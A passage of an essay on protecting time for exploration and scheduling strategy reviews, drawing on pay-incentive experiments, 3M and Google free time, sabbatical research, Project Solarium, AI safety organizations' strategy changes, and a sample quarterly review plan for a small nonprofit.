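The people who earned a share of the profits in every period mostly adjusted the old recipe. Those on a fixed wage and those who would earn a share only later could both experiment without losing money, but the fixed-wage group was less systematic. Only 55 percent of them kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those who would share the profits later. This suggests that exploration requires a period when failure isn't penalized, followed by a date after which results are rewarded.

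A threat to end the experiment early removed most of the benefit. Ederer and Manso told another group that they would earn half of the later profits, but that the experiment would end early if their early profits missed a threshold they could meet without exploring. Only 45 percent of this group ended at the school, compared with 65 percent when the experimenters also promised a payment to anyone they stopped early. A junior researcher on a one-year contract is in a similar position to the group without the promised payment.

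The experimenters put the best location somewhere new, so exploring was always the right choice. In real work it often isn't, and the experiment didn't measure how often. Gustavo Manso worked on both this study and the HHMI one, and both support a theory he had developed, so independent replication would be valuable. Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered one with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. It was still under way in March 2026.

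### Free time at 3M and Google

Since 1948, the manufacturer 3M has let its technical staff spend about 15 percent of their time on their own projects. The Post-it Note is the usual success story. Spencer Silver, a 3M chemist, made a weak adhesive in 1968, and in 1974 his colleague Art Fry thought of using it for bookmarks that wouldn't fall out of his hymnal. 3M began selling the notes across the United States in 1980, 12 years after Silver's discovery.

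In a 2004 letter to investors, Google's founders said they encouraged employees to spend 20 percent of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit the company. They credited this time with early versions of Google News and an advertising product, but employees were not entitled to it. In 2013 the news site Quartz reported that engineers now needed a manager's approval, and that managers had reason to refuse because the company judged them on their teams' output. Google replied that the programme still existed. Marissa Mayer, a former Google executive, said in 2015 that it was really 120 percent time because people did the extra project on top of a full week's work. Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of personnel, wrote the same year that staff were using about half of the 20 percent when the company last measured it.

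At 3M, the pressure came from a drive for efficiency. Starting in 2001, a new chief executive, James McNerney, introduced Six Sigma, a method for reducing defects and variation, and extended it to the research laboratories. Scientists had to justify projects earlier and document them more. In 2007, BusinessWeek reported that products less than five years old had fallen from a third of 3M's sales to a quarter. Other changes in those years may have contributed to the decline, but McNerney's successor thought the method was unsuitable for invention and relaxed its use in the laboratories.

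The free time could shrink at both companies while their rules stayed in place. If a project plan assumes five days of work a week, it leaves no room for the free day, and anyone who takes it makes colleagues late. Google's engineers were also in much the same position as the people whom Ederer and Manso paid for every period, because their main project counted towards their next performance review. To protect one day in five, a manager would have to plan projects for four days a week and check that staff were using the fifth for exploration.

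It is hard to say whether protected time produces enough to justify the hours it takes. By the break-even rule for reviews, a company that gives up a fifth of its working time must get 25 percent more out of the rest, while one that gives up a day a month needs only about 5 percent more. Companies advertise successes such as Post-it Notes and not the projects that failed, and neither company appears to have published a comparison that would settle the question.

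### What a sabbatical changes

A sabbatical protects exploration better than a free afternoon because the person is away and someone else has to do the job. Davidson, Eden and colleagues (2010), in *Sabbatical Leave*, tested its effects on academics at ten universities in Israel, New Zealand and the United States. They matched each of 129 people on sabbatical with a colleague who stayed at work and had the same rank, seniority, sex and department. All 258 filled in questionnaires before, during and after the leave. These are their average scores, where higher is worse:

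| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, on sabbatical | 2.78 | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| Stress, at work | 2.75 | 2.76 | 2.82 |
| Burnout, on sabbatical | 2.36 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Burnout, at work | 2.30 | 2.27 | 2.23 |

Stress and burnout scores both fell sharply during the leave. By the middle of the first semester back, most of the benefit had gone. Stress was still a little lower than before, but the remaining difference in burnout was small enough to be due to chance.

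The study measured wellbeing and what people felt they had gained, such as energy, free time and professional knowledge. It did not measure judgment, such as whether the academics chose better research questions or abandoned weak projects sooner after they returned. Rested people may well decide better, but this study can't show it. The participants were also self-selected, as only 129 of the 819 people on leave the researchers approached completed all three questionnaires.

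People who detached themselves from work during their leave benefited most. Their stress and burnout were still lower after they returned, which was not true of people who had stayed in touch with work. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rest and rethink a strategy in the same three months, because a researcher who spends her leave reading about AI timelines has hardly detached herself from work.

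People on sabbatical may also need to recover before they can explore. DJ DiDonna of Harvard Business School and his colleagues asked 50 professionals how they had spent their sabbaticals. *The Transformative Potential of Sabbaticals*, Nonprofit Quarterly's adaptation of the published study, says they also asked how the leave had affected people after they returned. DiDonna told Time, in *What Workplaces Gain When Younger Workers Take Sabbaticals*, that people typically recovered first, then explored, and finally practised a new way of living or working. Interviews with no comparison group can't show how common this sequence is. But if it is typical, someone exhausted by two years of urgency could take a month off and return to work before exploring anything.

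### Leave and thinking time in AI safety

In March 2023, Holden Karnofsky took leave as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy to explore working directly on AI safety. He planned to be away for at least three months and was particularly interested in safety standards for AI companies. Alexander Berger, the other chief executive, ran the organization in the meantime. Karnofsky became Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy later that year instead of returning to his old job, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

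Unlike Google's free time, Karnofsky's leave came with someone to take over his work and the option to return if the exploration failed. That made it more like the HHMI appointments, which reduce funding gradually. He already had a direction in mind, though, and might have changed jobs without taking leave. Few people in the field have a co-director who can take over or an employer that can spare them.

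Training programmes can build in exploration at less expense, because newcomers have no job to leave. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also supervises researchers through MATS. His trainees begin with several weeks of exploration, ending in a short research sprint, and some then go on to a longer project. He also teaches that research starts with a stage of learning about a problem, before there is a hypothesis to test. But the sprint helps decide who continues, so trainees have a reason to pick safe topics, much as the threat of an early end kept people in the business district. A programme could reduce this effect by grading what trainees learned from failed ideas as well as what worked.

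*“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)* (Raemon, 2018) passed on advice from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, for people outside such programmes. Critch thought that a four-hour block differs in kind from a spare half hour, and a whole week from a four-hour block. He used shorter blocks to decide which questions deserved longer ones. For example, he might spend half an hour considering whether four hours on a question would be useful.

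Suppose someone with ten questions spends half an hour on each, chooses three to study for four hours each, and then spends a 40-hour week on the best. This takes 57 hours, whereas a week on every question would take 400. She will sometimes discard a question that would have become interesting on the second day. The procedure is most useful to someone with a deadline, who can nearly always find half an hour but would never commit a week without a reason.

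Critch also suggested, more drastically, that people with three years of comfortable savings quit their jobs and study AI full time for as long as they needed, perhaps six months to two years, stopping before worries about money began to distort their thinking. He wanted them to write down their plan and show it to two to four people who think differently from one another. This advice rests on his experience rather than data, and it suits only people who can direct their own study. Raemon, who had reacted to AI risk with alarm and become steadily more miserable for three years, thought people should pace themselves for a marathon even with ten years left.

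### Questions that can wait for better AI

In 2026, three AI strategy researchers argued for putting off many of the field's most important questions, because there are more questions than people to work on them and AI will eventually make this kind of research far more plentiful. They focused on the period before the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level, which they guessed would take about five years, though it could take anywhere from one and a half to 15. Work done now is worth much less if its results matter only after that period.

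Suppose it would take a researcher ten weeks to work out how countries should divide resources in space. Once research capacity is 100 times greater, the same work will take up as small a share of it as half a day's work does today. If nobody needs the answer before then, doing the work now saves the future the equivalent of half a day, but uses ten weeks that could have gone to a decision people face next year. The three would postpone most detailed work on space governance, on laws for living alongside superintelligent AI, and on making deals with advanced AI systems. They would focus more on how early AI will affect institutions, whether power will become concentrated, and which early choices will be hard to reverse.

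They allow several exceptions. A brief first look at a postponed question is worthwhile in case it turns out to be urgent. Some ideas need years to mature no matter how many researchers work on them, and some coalitions take years to build. Developing new concepts may also be harder to automate than research that uses existing ones, so people should keep doing it.

The argument depends on AI being good at strategy before the big decisions arrive. If AI speeds up the building of more powerful AI before it becomes a reliable adviser, people will face those decisions without the help they were counting on. The three acknowledge that the order is uncertain, and that early systems could overwhelm people with convincing but poor research. Strategic advice can't be checked the way a mathematical proof can, so it may be hard to tell when it has become good enough to rely on. An organization that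 postpones a question could therefore write down the date by which it needs an answer, and start work itself if AI can't supply one in time.

If the argument is right, it weakens the case for copying HHMI. A five-year appointment to study whatever seems interesting could produce its best results just as AI makes that kind of work easy. A few weeks of exploration at the start of a project, or a few months before choosing an agenda, would still be worthwhile because people would use the results before then. The lemonade-stand participants who found the school also did most of their experimenting early, while they still had time to benefit from it.

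But nobody can sort the questions without exploring a little. One of the prompts the three used is close to a premortem. You imagine that AI has been rapidly improving itself for a year and things have gone badly wrong, then say what you wish you had understood earlier. Half an hour on this prompt is a reasonable use of the first free afternoon.

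## Scheduled strategy reviews

A strategy review is a set time for an organization to ask whether its goals and approach are still right, rather than whether it is on schedule. Protected time lets people look for something better to do, but the organization still needs a set date for considering a switch. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower had 21 people spend about six weeks working out three rival policies towards the Soviet Union. The exercise, Project Solarium, took place while American soldiers were still fighting in Korea.

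### Three teams at the War College

Eisenhower had been in office for less than four months when he discussed the Cold War with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in the White House solarium on May 8. According to Hudson (2023), in *Solarium at 70*, Dulles argued that time was working against the United States, and Eisenhower disagreed. Instead of settling the matter himself, he asked for a separate team to develop each of three policies:

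| Team | Policy | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| A | Containment: stop Soviet expansion, mainly by political and economic means, without much more risk of general war | George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised containment |
| B | A line in the sand: threaten war if the Soviet Union crosses a stated boundary | Major General James McCormack, an expert on nuclear weapons |
| C | Rollback: reduce the territory under Soviet control, if necessary by covert or military action | Vice Admiral Richard Conolly |

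Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, wanted each team to prepare its policy as a lawyer prepares a case for court. *Project Solarium* (Smith, Clayton and Bray, 2025) reprints his instructions, in which he asked for costs in money and casualties, timetables, the effect on allies and any action needed from Congress. A separate panel wrote the detailed terms of reference. Kennan recalled that his team could say where it disagreed with the policy it had to present.

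In *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, Eisenhower asked departments to release anyone the project needed. The plan attached to his memo put government staff on "temporary but full time duty" at the National War College, gave them typists, budget advisers and access to outside experts, and scheduled two rehearsals. It also included frequent joint sessions, so each team probably had a good idea of what the others would argue, although Smith and colleagues emphasize that the teams worked independently.

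Cutler first aimed for a presentation around July 1, but Eisenhower later set aside all of July 16. In *Memorandum for the Record*, Cutler planned two hours for each team, starting at 8:30, with all questions at the end. Eisenhower worried that questions after each talk would cut into the time for later ones. The National Security Council's minutes (1953) list 60 people at the meeting. Smith and colleagues estimate that the project took only about a day of Eisenhower's time at the start and another at the end, plus occasional check-ins.

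### From three reports to one policy

When the teams had finished, Eisenhower told them that the similarities between their policies mattered more than the differences, and asked them to combine the best features into one policy. They refused because they disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted and thought they could produce only a "watered-down position". Cutler noted that Eisenhower "seemed very put out".

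The Council's staff therefore summarized the reports, and its planning board drafted a policy. Ministers were still arguing about the draft in October. For the October 7 meeting (National Security Council, 1953), Cutler had reduced each disagreement to a paragraph for "Side A" and another for "Side B". The secretary of defense asked who was on which side. Eisenhower said he would prefer not to know, and that the Council would work better if nobody made an issue of it. A small organization could copy this at no cost, although in a group of ten people everyone may recognize who holds each view anyway.

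The Council adopted the policy, NSC 162/2, on October 29. Smith and colleagues describe Solarium as taking just over six weeks from inception to presidential decision, but turning the presentations into an agreed policy took another 15 weeks. Anyone who copies the three-team format should expect reconciling the teams' work to take longer than producing it.

Much of the October argument was about how long the urgency would last. The Truman administration's strategy had warned of a "year of maximum danger", but team C, the most aggressive of the three, had rejected the idea. The treasury secretary, George Humphrey, asked whether the country should rearm desperately for some expected date or prepare for a threat that would last many years. He said a country could put up with things for one year that it could not stand for ten. A nonprofit that has cancelled holidays and reviews for two years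 because AI might arrive soon faces the same question.

It is hard to say whether Solarium produced a better policy than ordinary staff work would have. NSC 162/2 relied heavily on nuclear weapons, partly to save money. The National Park Service says the American arsenal grew from one thousand weapons in 1953 to over eighteen thousand in 1961. Hudson cites one critic who objects that defence costs kept rising anyway, and another who found that team B never clearly defined its line. Other studies also contributed to the policy. Hudson knows of no later president who repeated the exercise, so there is nothing to compare it with.

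### Whether Eisenhower had already chosen

Several historians think that Eisenhower knew roughly what he wanted before the teams met. In 1962 Glenn Snyder wrote that Eisenhower and his senior officials already favoured containment with slight changes. Richard Immerman later argued that Eisenhower "stacked the deck". Eisenhower chose Kennan to lead team A over Paul Nitze, the more hawkish author of Truman's strategy. He also put Andrew Goodpaster, an officer, on team C, and Goodpaster said he was there to moderate its proposals. A possible fourth team, which would have argued for preventive war, never met. Robert Bowie, a senior State Department planner, thought Eisenhower wanted officials to hear the arguments before he announced the decision to them.

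Hudson calls Immerman's evidence circumstantial. The appointments are also hard to interpret, because the list attached to Eisenhower's memo proposed civilians to lead teams B and C, but military officers ended up leading both. Some of the people he wanted may have been busy.

Team A's report is a better reason to doubt that Eisenhower controlled the outcome. He wanted to contain the Soviet Union at a price the economy could bear. But according to *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (Lay, 1953), team A concluded that its policy would exceed the budget, that the country could afford this for ten years or more, and that there was no urgent economic case for cutting taxes. Eisenhower kept the team's basic policy but overruled it on spending. He also took ideas from the other teams, such as announcing which Soviet advances would mean war.

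Eisenhower probably leaned towards containment from the start. If so, Solarium is better evidence that a review can help people understand and carry out a strategy than that it can help them find a new one. Goodpaster, who became his staff secretary, said that once the administration shared one controlling idea, the president no longer had to influence every decision.

A director can check whether strategy reviews ever change her mind. Before she hears the case for each option, she writes down which one she prefers and how sure she is. If she is 95 percent sure before every review and never changes her mind, she should either shorten the reviews or let someone else make the decision.

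### What a date does

Without a fixed date, someone has to ask for a review while everyone is busy, and asking suggests that something is wrong with the plan. When a review is already scheduled, anyone who wants to skip it has to argue for skipping it. Once Eisenhower had reserved July 16, nobody needed to persuade the Council to spare a day.

Using separate teams protected options that would have received ten minutes in an ordinary meeting. Unlike a red team, each Solarium team had to explain how its own policy would work and what it would cost. This takes far more effort than criticism, so it mattered that the members had been released from their usual jobs. Someone who runs a project all day and has only the evening to write the case for closing it will probably write a weak one.

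The arrangement protects only the options on the list. The historian Melvyn Leffler noted that no Solarium team examined détente, a deliberate easing of tensions with the Soviet Union. In a small organization, the staff could add one option to the list without the director's approval.

Solarium happened once, after a change of president, but the NSC Planning Board reviewed basic security policy every year. In 1956 the board found the strategy "generally valid and sound", recommended some shifts in emphasis and asked the Council to schedule a further review of certain parts. Cutler, in *Draft Briefing Note for 364th NSC Meeting*, reported that the board had devoted much of two months to the 1958 review. Confirming that a strategy is sound is a good result, but much of two months is a lot of time for an annual review if most reviews end that way.

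The Kennedy administration dismantled most of this system after taking office in 1961. Its national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, considered it too formal and "too paperbound". The annual reviews had continued through several years of the Cold War, but they depended on the president's support.

### When the news keeps changing

An organization can also review its strategy after important events. In early 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum urged people working on AI safety to do so. Within a few months, the forecast dates for human-level AI had moved closer, Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, OpenAI had found that models improved when they reasoned for longer, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched much of that progress at low cost. OpenAI and its partners had also announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres. The writer thought that these and other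 developments had made many AI governance strategies obsolete, and that groups that had planned around a Democratic administration or European regulation, for example, needed to reconsider.

The advice about governments was sound, since a lobbying plan depends on who is in power. The writer acknowledged that other conclusions were less certain. The post suggested that researchers outside the leading companies would have less and less to contribute. One reader saw the opposite trend in the previous year, when openly available models had come closer to the best ones and company researchers mostly seemed worse placed to do research than outsiders. A strategy review held in the same month as the news leaves little time to find out which view is right.

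By contrast, the leader of a group that campaigns to pause AI development argued that a strategy needing revision with every new model was badly chosen, and that people should pick work that makes sense on many timelines. She had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. They counted only what a project would achieve by its end, even though much of its value might come earlier.

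Switching projects because timelines have shortened can reduce how much a team produces. Suppose a project would produce 2 units of value in its first year, 4 in its second and 6 in its third. A team that now expects to have only two years might drop it, spend three months searching and find a project that produces 3 units a year straight away. The replacement would produce 5.25 units in the remaining 21 months, less than the 6 units the original would have produced over the two years.

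But she was also recommending her own campaign as an example of robust work, and a review has to establish whether a plan is robust. Even a campaign for a pause has to decide which politicians to approach, and an election can change that overnight. Another reader objected that better forecasts help people make important decisions and persuade officials who don't yet expect powerful AI, but agreed that people plan too much around a single year.

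Reviews triggered by events happen quickly if people notice the events, but a project that slowly becomes less useful may never trigger one. Under sustained urgency, there is also so much news that a group could hold a review every week or get used to ignoring the news. Scheduled reviews catch slow changes but can come late. If changes happen at random times, a group with quarterly reviews waits an average of 6.5 weeks to consider one, and a group with annual reviews waits 26 weeks.

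Combining quarterly reviews with a written list of triggers shortens the wait between an important change and the group's consideration of it. If the triggers catch 60 percent of important changes within a week, and the reviews catch the rest, the average wait falls to 3.2 weeks. With the triggers alone, the group might never consider the other 40 percent.

### Strategy reviews in AI safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that was among the first to work on AI alignment, has been unusually open about changing its strategy. In November 2018 it announced several research directions that it had begun the year before, and said it would keep most of the results private by default. In December 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. In January 2024 it announced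 that policy and public communication now came ahead of research, and that it wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

In early 2026, a researcher who had helped write an early proposal for AI companies' pause rules published a short series of essays asking whether the AI safety community had already lost. The first described the community's plan as of 2024. The second explained why the researcher had become more pessimistic about that plan, and the third was to explain why the researcher still thought the community had not lost.

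| Review | What prompted it | Evidence | What changed | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, 2018 | New research ideas and a need for staff | Its leaders' judgment of the ideas | Public explanation, hiring and more secrecy | About a year after the work began |
| Institute, 2020 | Slow progress | Its leaders' judgment of about three years' work | It stopped making this research its main focus | About three years after the work began |
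| Institute, 2024 | Pessimism about solving alignment in time, and new public interest in AI | The state of research, and the response to ChatGPT and later models | Policy and communication came first | Three years after the 2020 update |
| Essays, 2026 | A writing residency | Weaker company promises, faster AI progress, disappointing research and a hostile US administration | One person's outlook | About two years after the plan |

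Three years is not obviously too long for difficult research. The institute then took another three years to announce a settled replacement, which is more worrying. This criticism is partly unfair, since its staff were already campaigning publicly in 2023 and the 2024 update partly described a change that had already happened. The institute could also hardly have planned for the public's reaction to ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. But a review date in 2021 or 2022 would at least have forced it to say which options it was considering. Its secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to help, because few people could judge research they hadn't seen.

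The 2026 essays usefully compared the present with a plan. However, the researcher didn't write down their 2024 understanding of "the plan" until 2026, when hindsight could easily have changed it. Some of the evidence had also been available for a year or more, including the 2024 election and the first measurements showing steady growth in the length of tasks AI could complete. The immediate prompt for the essays was a residency, so a commitment to write may have led the researcher to review the plan when no single piece of news had.

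Readers found mistakes a lone reviewer can easily make. The researcher had claimed that AI safety no longer really existed independently of Anthropic, and one reader pointed to the many organizations other than Anthropic. Another thought the claim was plausible for technical work but false for policy and public opinion. The essays offered no count of people or money that could settle the question. The main difference between these essays and a strategy review is that no organization had to act on the essays.

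Few AI safety organizations seem to publish a regular schedule for reconsidering their strategy. Coefficient Giving has published annual accounts of its progress and plans for years, but these mostly cover what it will do and give little space to the case for options it rejected. The AI Futures Project has been updating its timeline forecasts about every quarter, and another group could find these updates useful in a strategy review. No organization was responsible for carrying out the proposal to reconsider the field's alarm in 2028.

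### A schedule for ten people

Suppose a nonprofit with ten staff tests AI agents and briefs lawmakers on the results. It holds a strategy review on the second Tuesday of each quarter. A week earlier, three pairs of staff each spend a full day writing a two-page case for one option: continuing the present plan, moving most of the staff to policy work, or an option the staff choose. Nobody makes the case for continuing a project they lead. Colleagues cover the pairs' other work that day.

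A pair that starts without set questions may waste the morning. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, has published notes on 11 ways of making a strategy for the field. One was to list the risks and work out how to block each step towards disaster. Applied to five major risks, this method produced about 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of actions, most of them small fixes with no clear order of priority. Working backwards through a few milestones gave a clearer direction. The nonprofit could therefore ask each pair for the result it wants in 18 months, the milestones on the way, the work for the next quarter, and an observation that would show the option was wrong.

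The review itself takes four hours:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Everyone reads the three cases in silence and privately writes down a choice, with a probability that it is the best. |
| 9:30 | Each pair has 20 minutes to present. Nobody asks questions yet. |
| 10:30 | Break |
| 10:45 | Questions to all three pairs |
| 11:45 | Everyone writes down a choice again. |
| 12:00 | Discussion, starting with anyone whose choice changed |
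| 12:45 | The director decides, or names a date within two weeks when she will. |

She then spends half a day writing down the decision, her reasons for rejecting the other two options, and the triggers for the next quarter. She should keep this list short:

- A funder that provides more than a third of the budget withdraws.
- A company cuts off the nonprofit's access to its models for more than four weeks.
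- Control of the legislature changes.
- A public model scores above 90 percent on the nonprofit's hardest test.

New models and new timeline forecasts are not on the list. If a model matters to this plan, it will show up in the test score. One person checks the list every Monday. If a listed event has happened, three people meet for two hours within a week to decide whether to bring the full review forward, but not to choose a new strategy.

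| Work | Person-hours per quarter |
|---|---|
| Three pairs, one day each | 48 |
| Ten people at the review | 40 |
| Director's written decision | 4 |
| Checking triggers | 1 |
| Two trigger meetings | 12 |
| Total | 105 |

Ten people work about 5,200 hours in a quarter, so the schedule takes 2 percent of their time. That is about as long as one person at BlueDot spent thinking about strategy in a single January. By the break-even rule, counting only the current quarter, the schedule is worth the time if it has slightly more than a 2 percent chance of finding a plan twice as good. If the better plan would raise the group's output by only 25 percent, the chance has to be about 8 percent.

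Once a year the pairs could have a full week instead of a day. That quarter's total would rise to 297 hours, or 5.7 percent, and the average over the year to 2.9 percent. The director would need to keep some time free the following month, because a lot of work can remain after a good presentation, as it did when the Solarium teams refused to merge their plans.

At some point in the second year, a review will fall two days before a report is due. The nonprofit can agree now on a one-hour version for such weeks, in which people reread the last set of cases and vote on whether anything has changed enough to need a full review. The director may use this version once a year. She may also move a review by up to a week, but only if she sends the board the new date in the message announcing the move. The board expects her written decision every quarter, so it will notice if one doesn't arrive.
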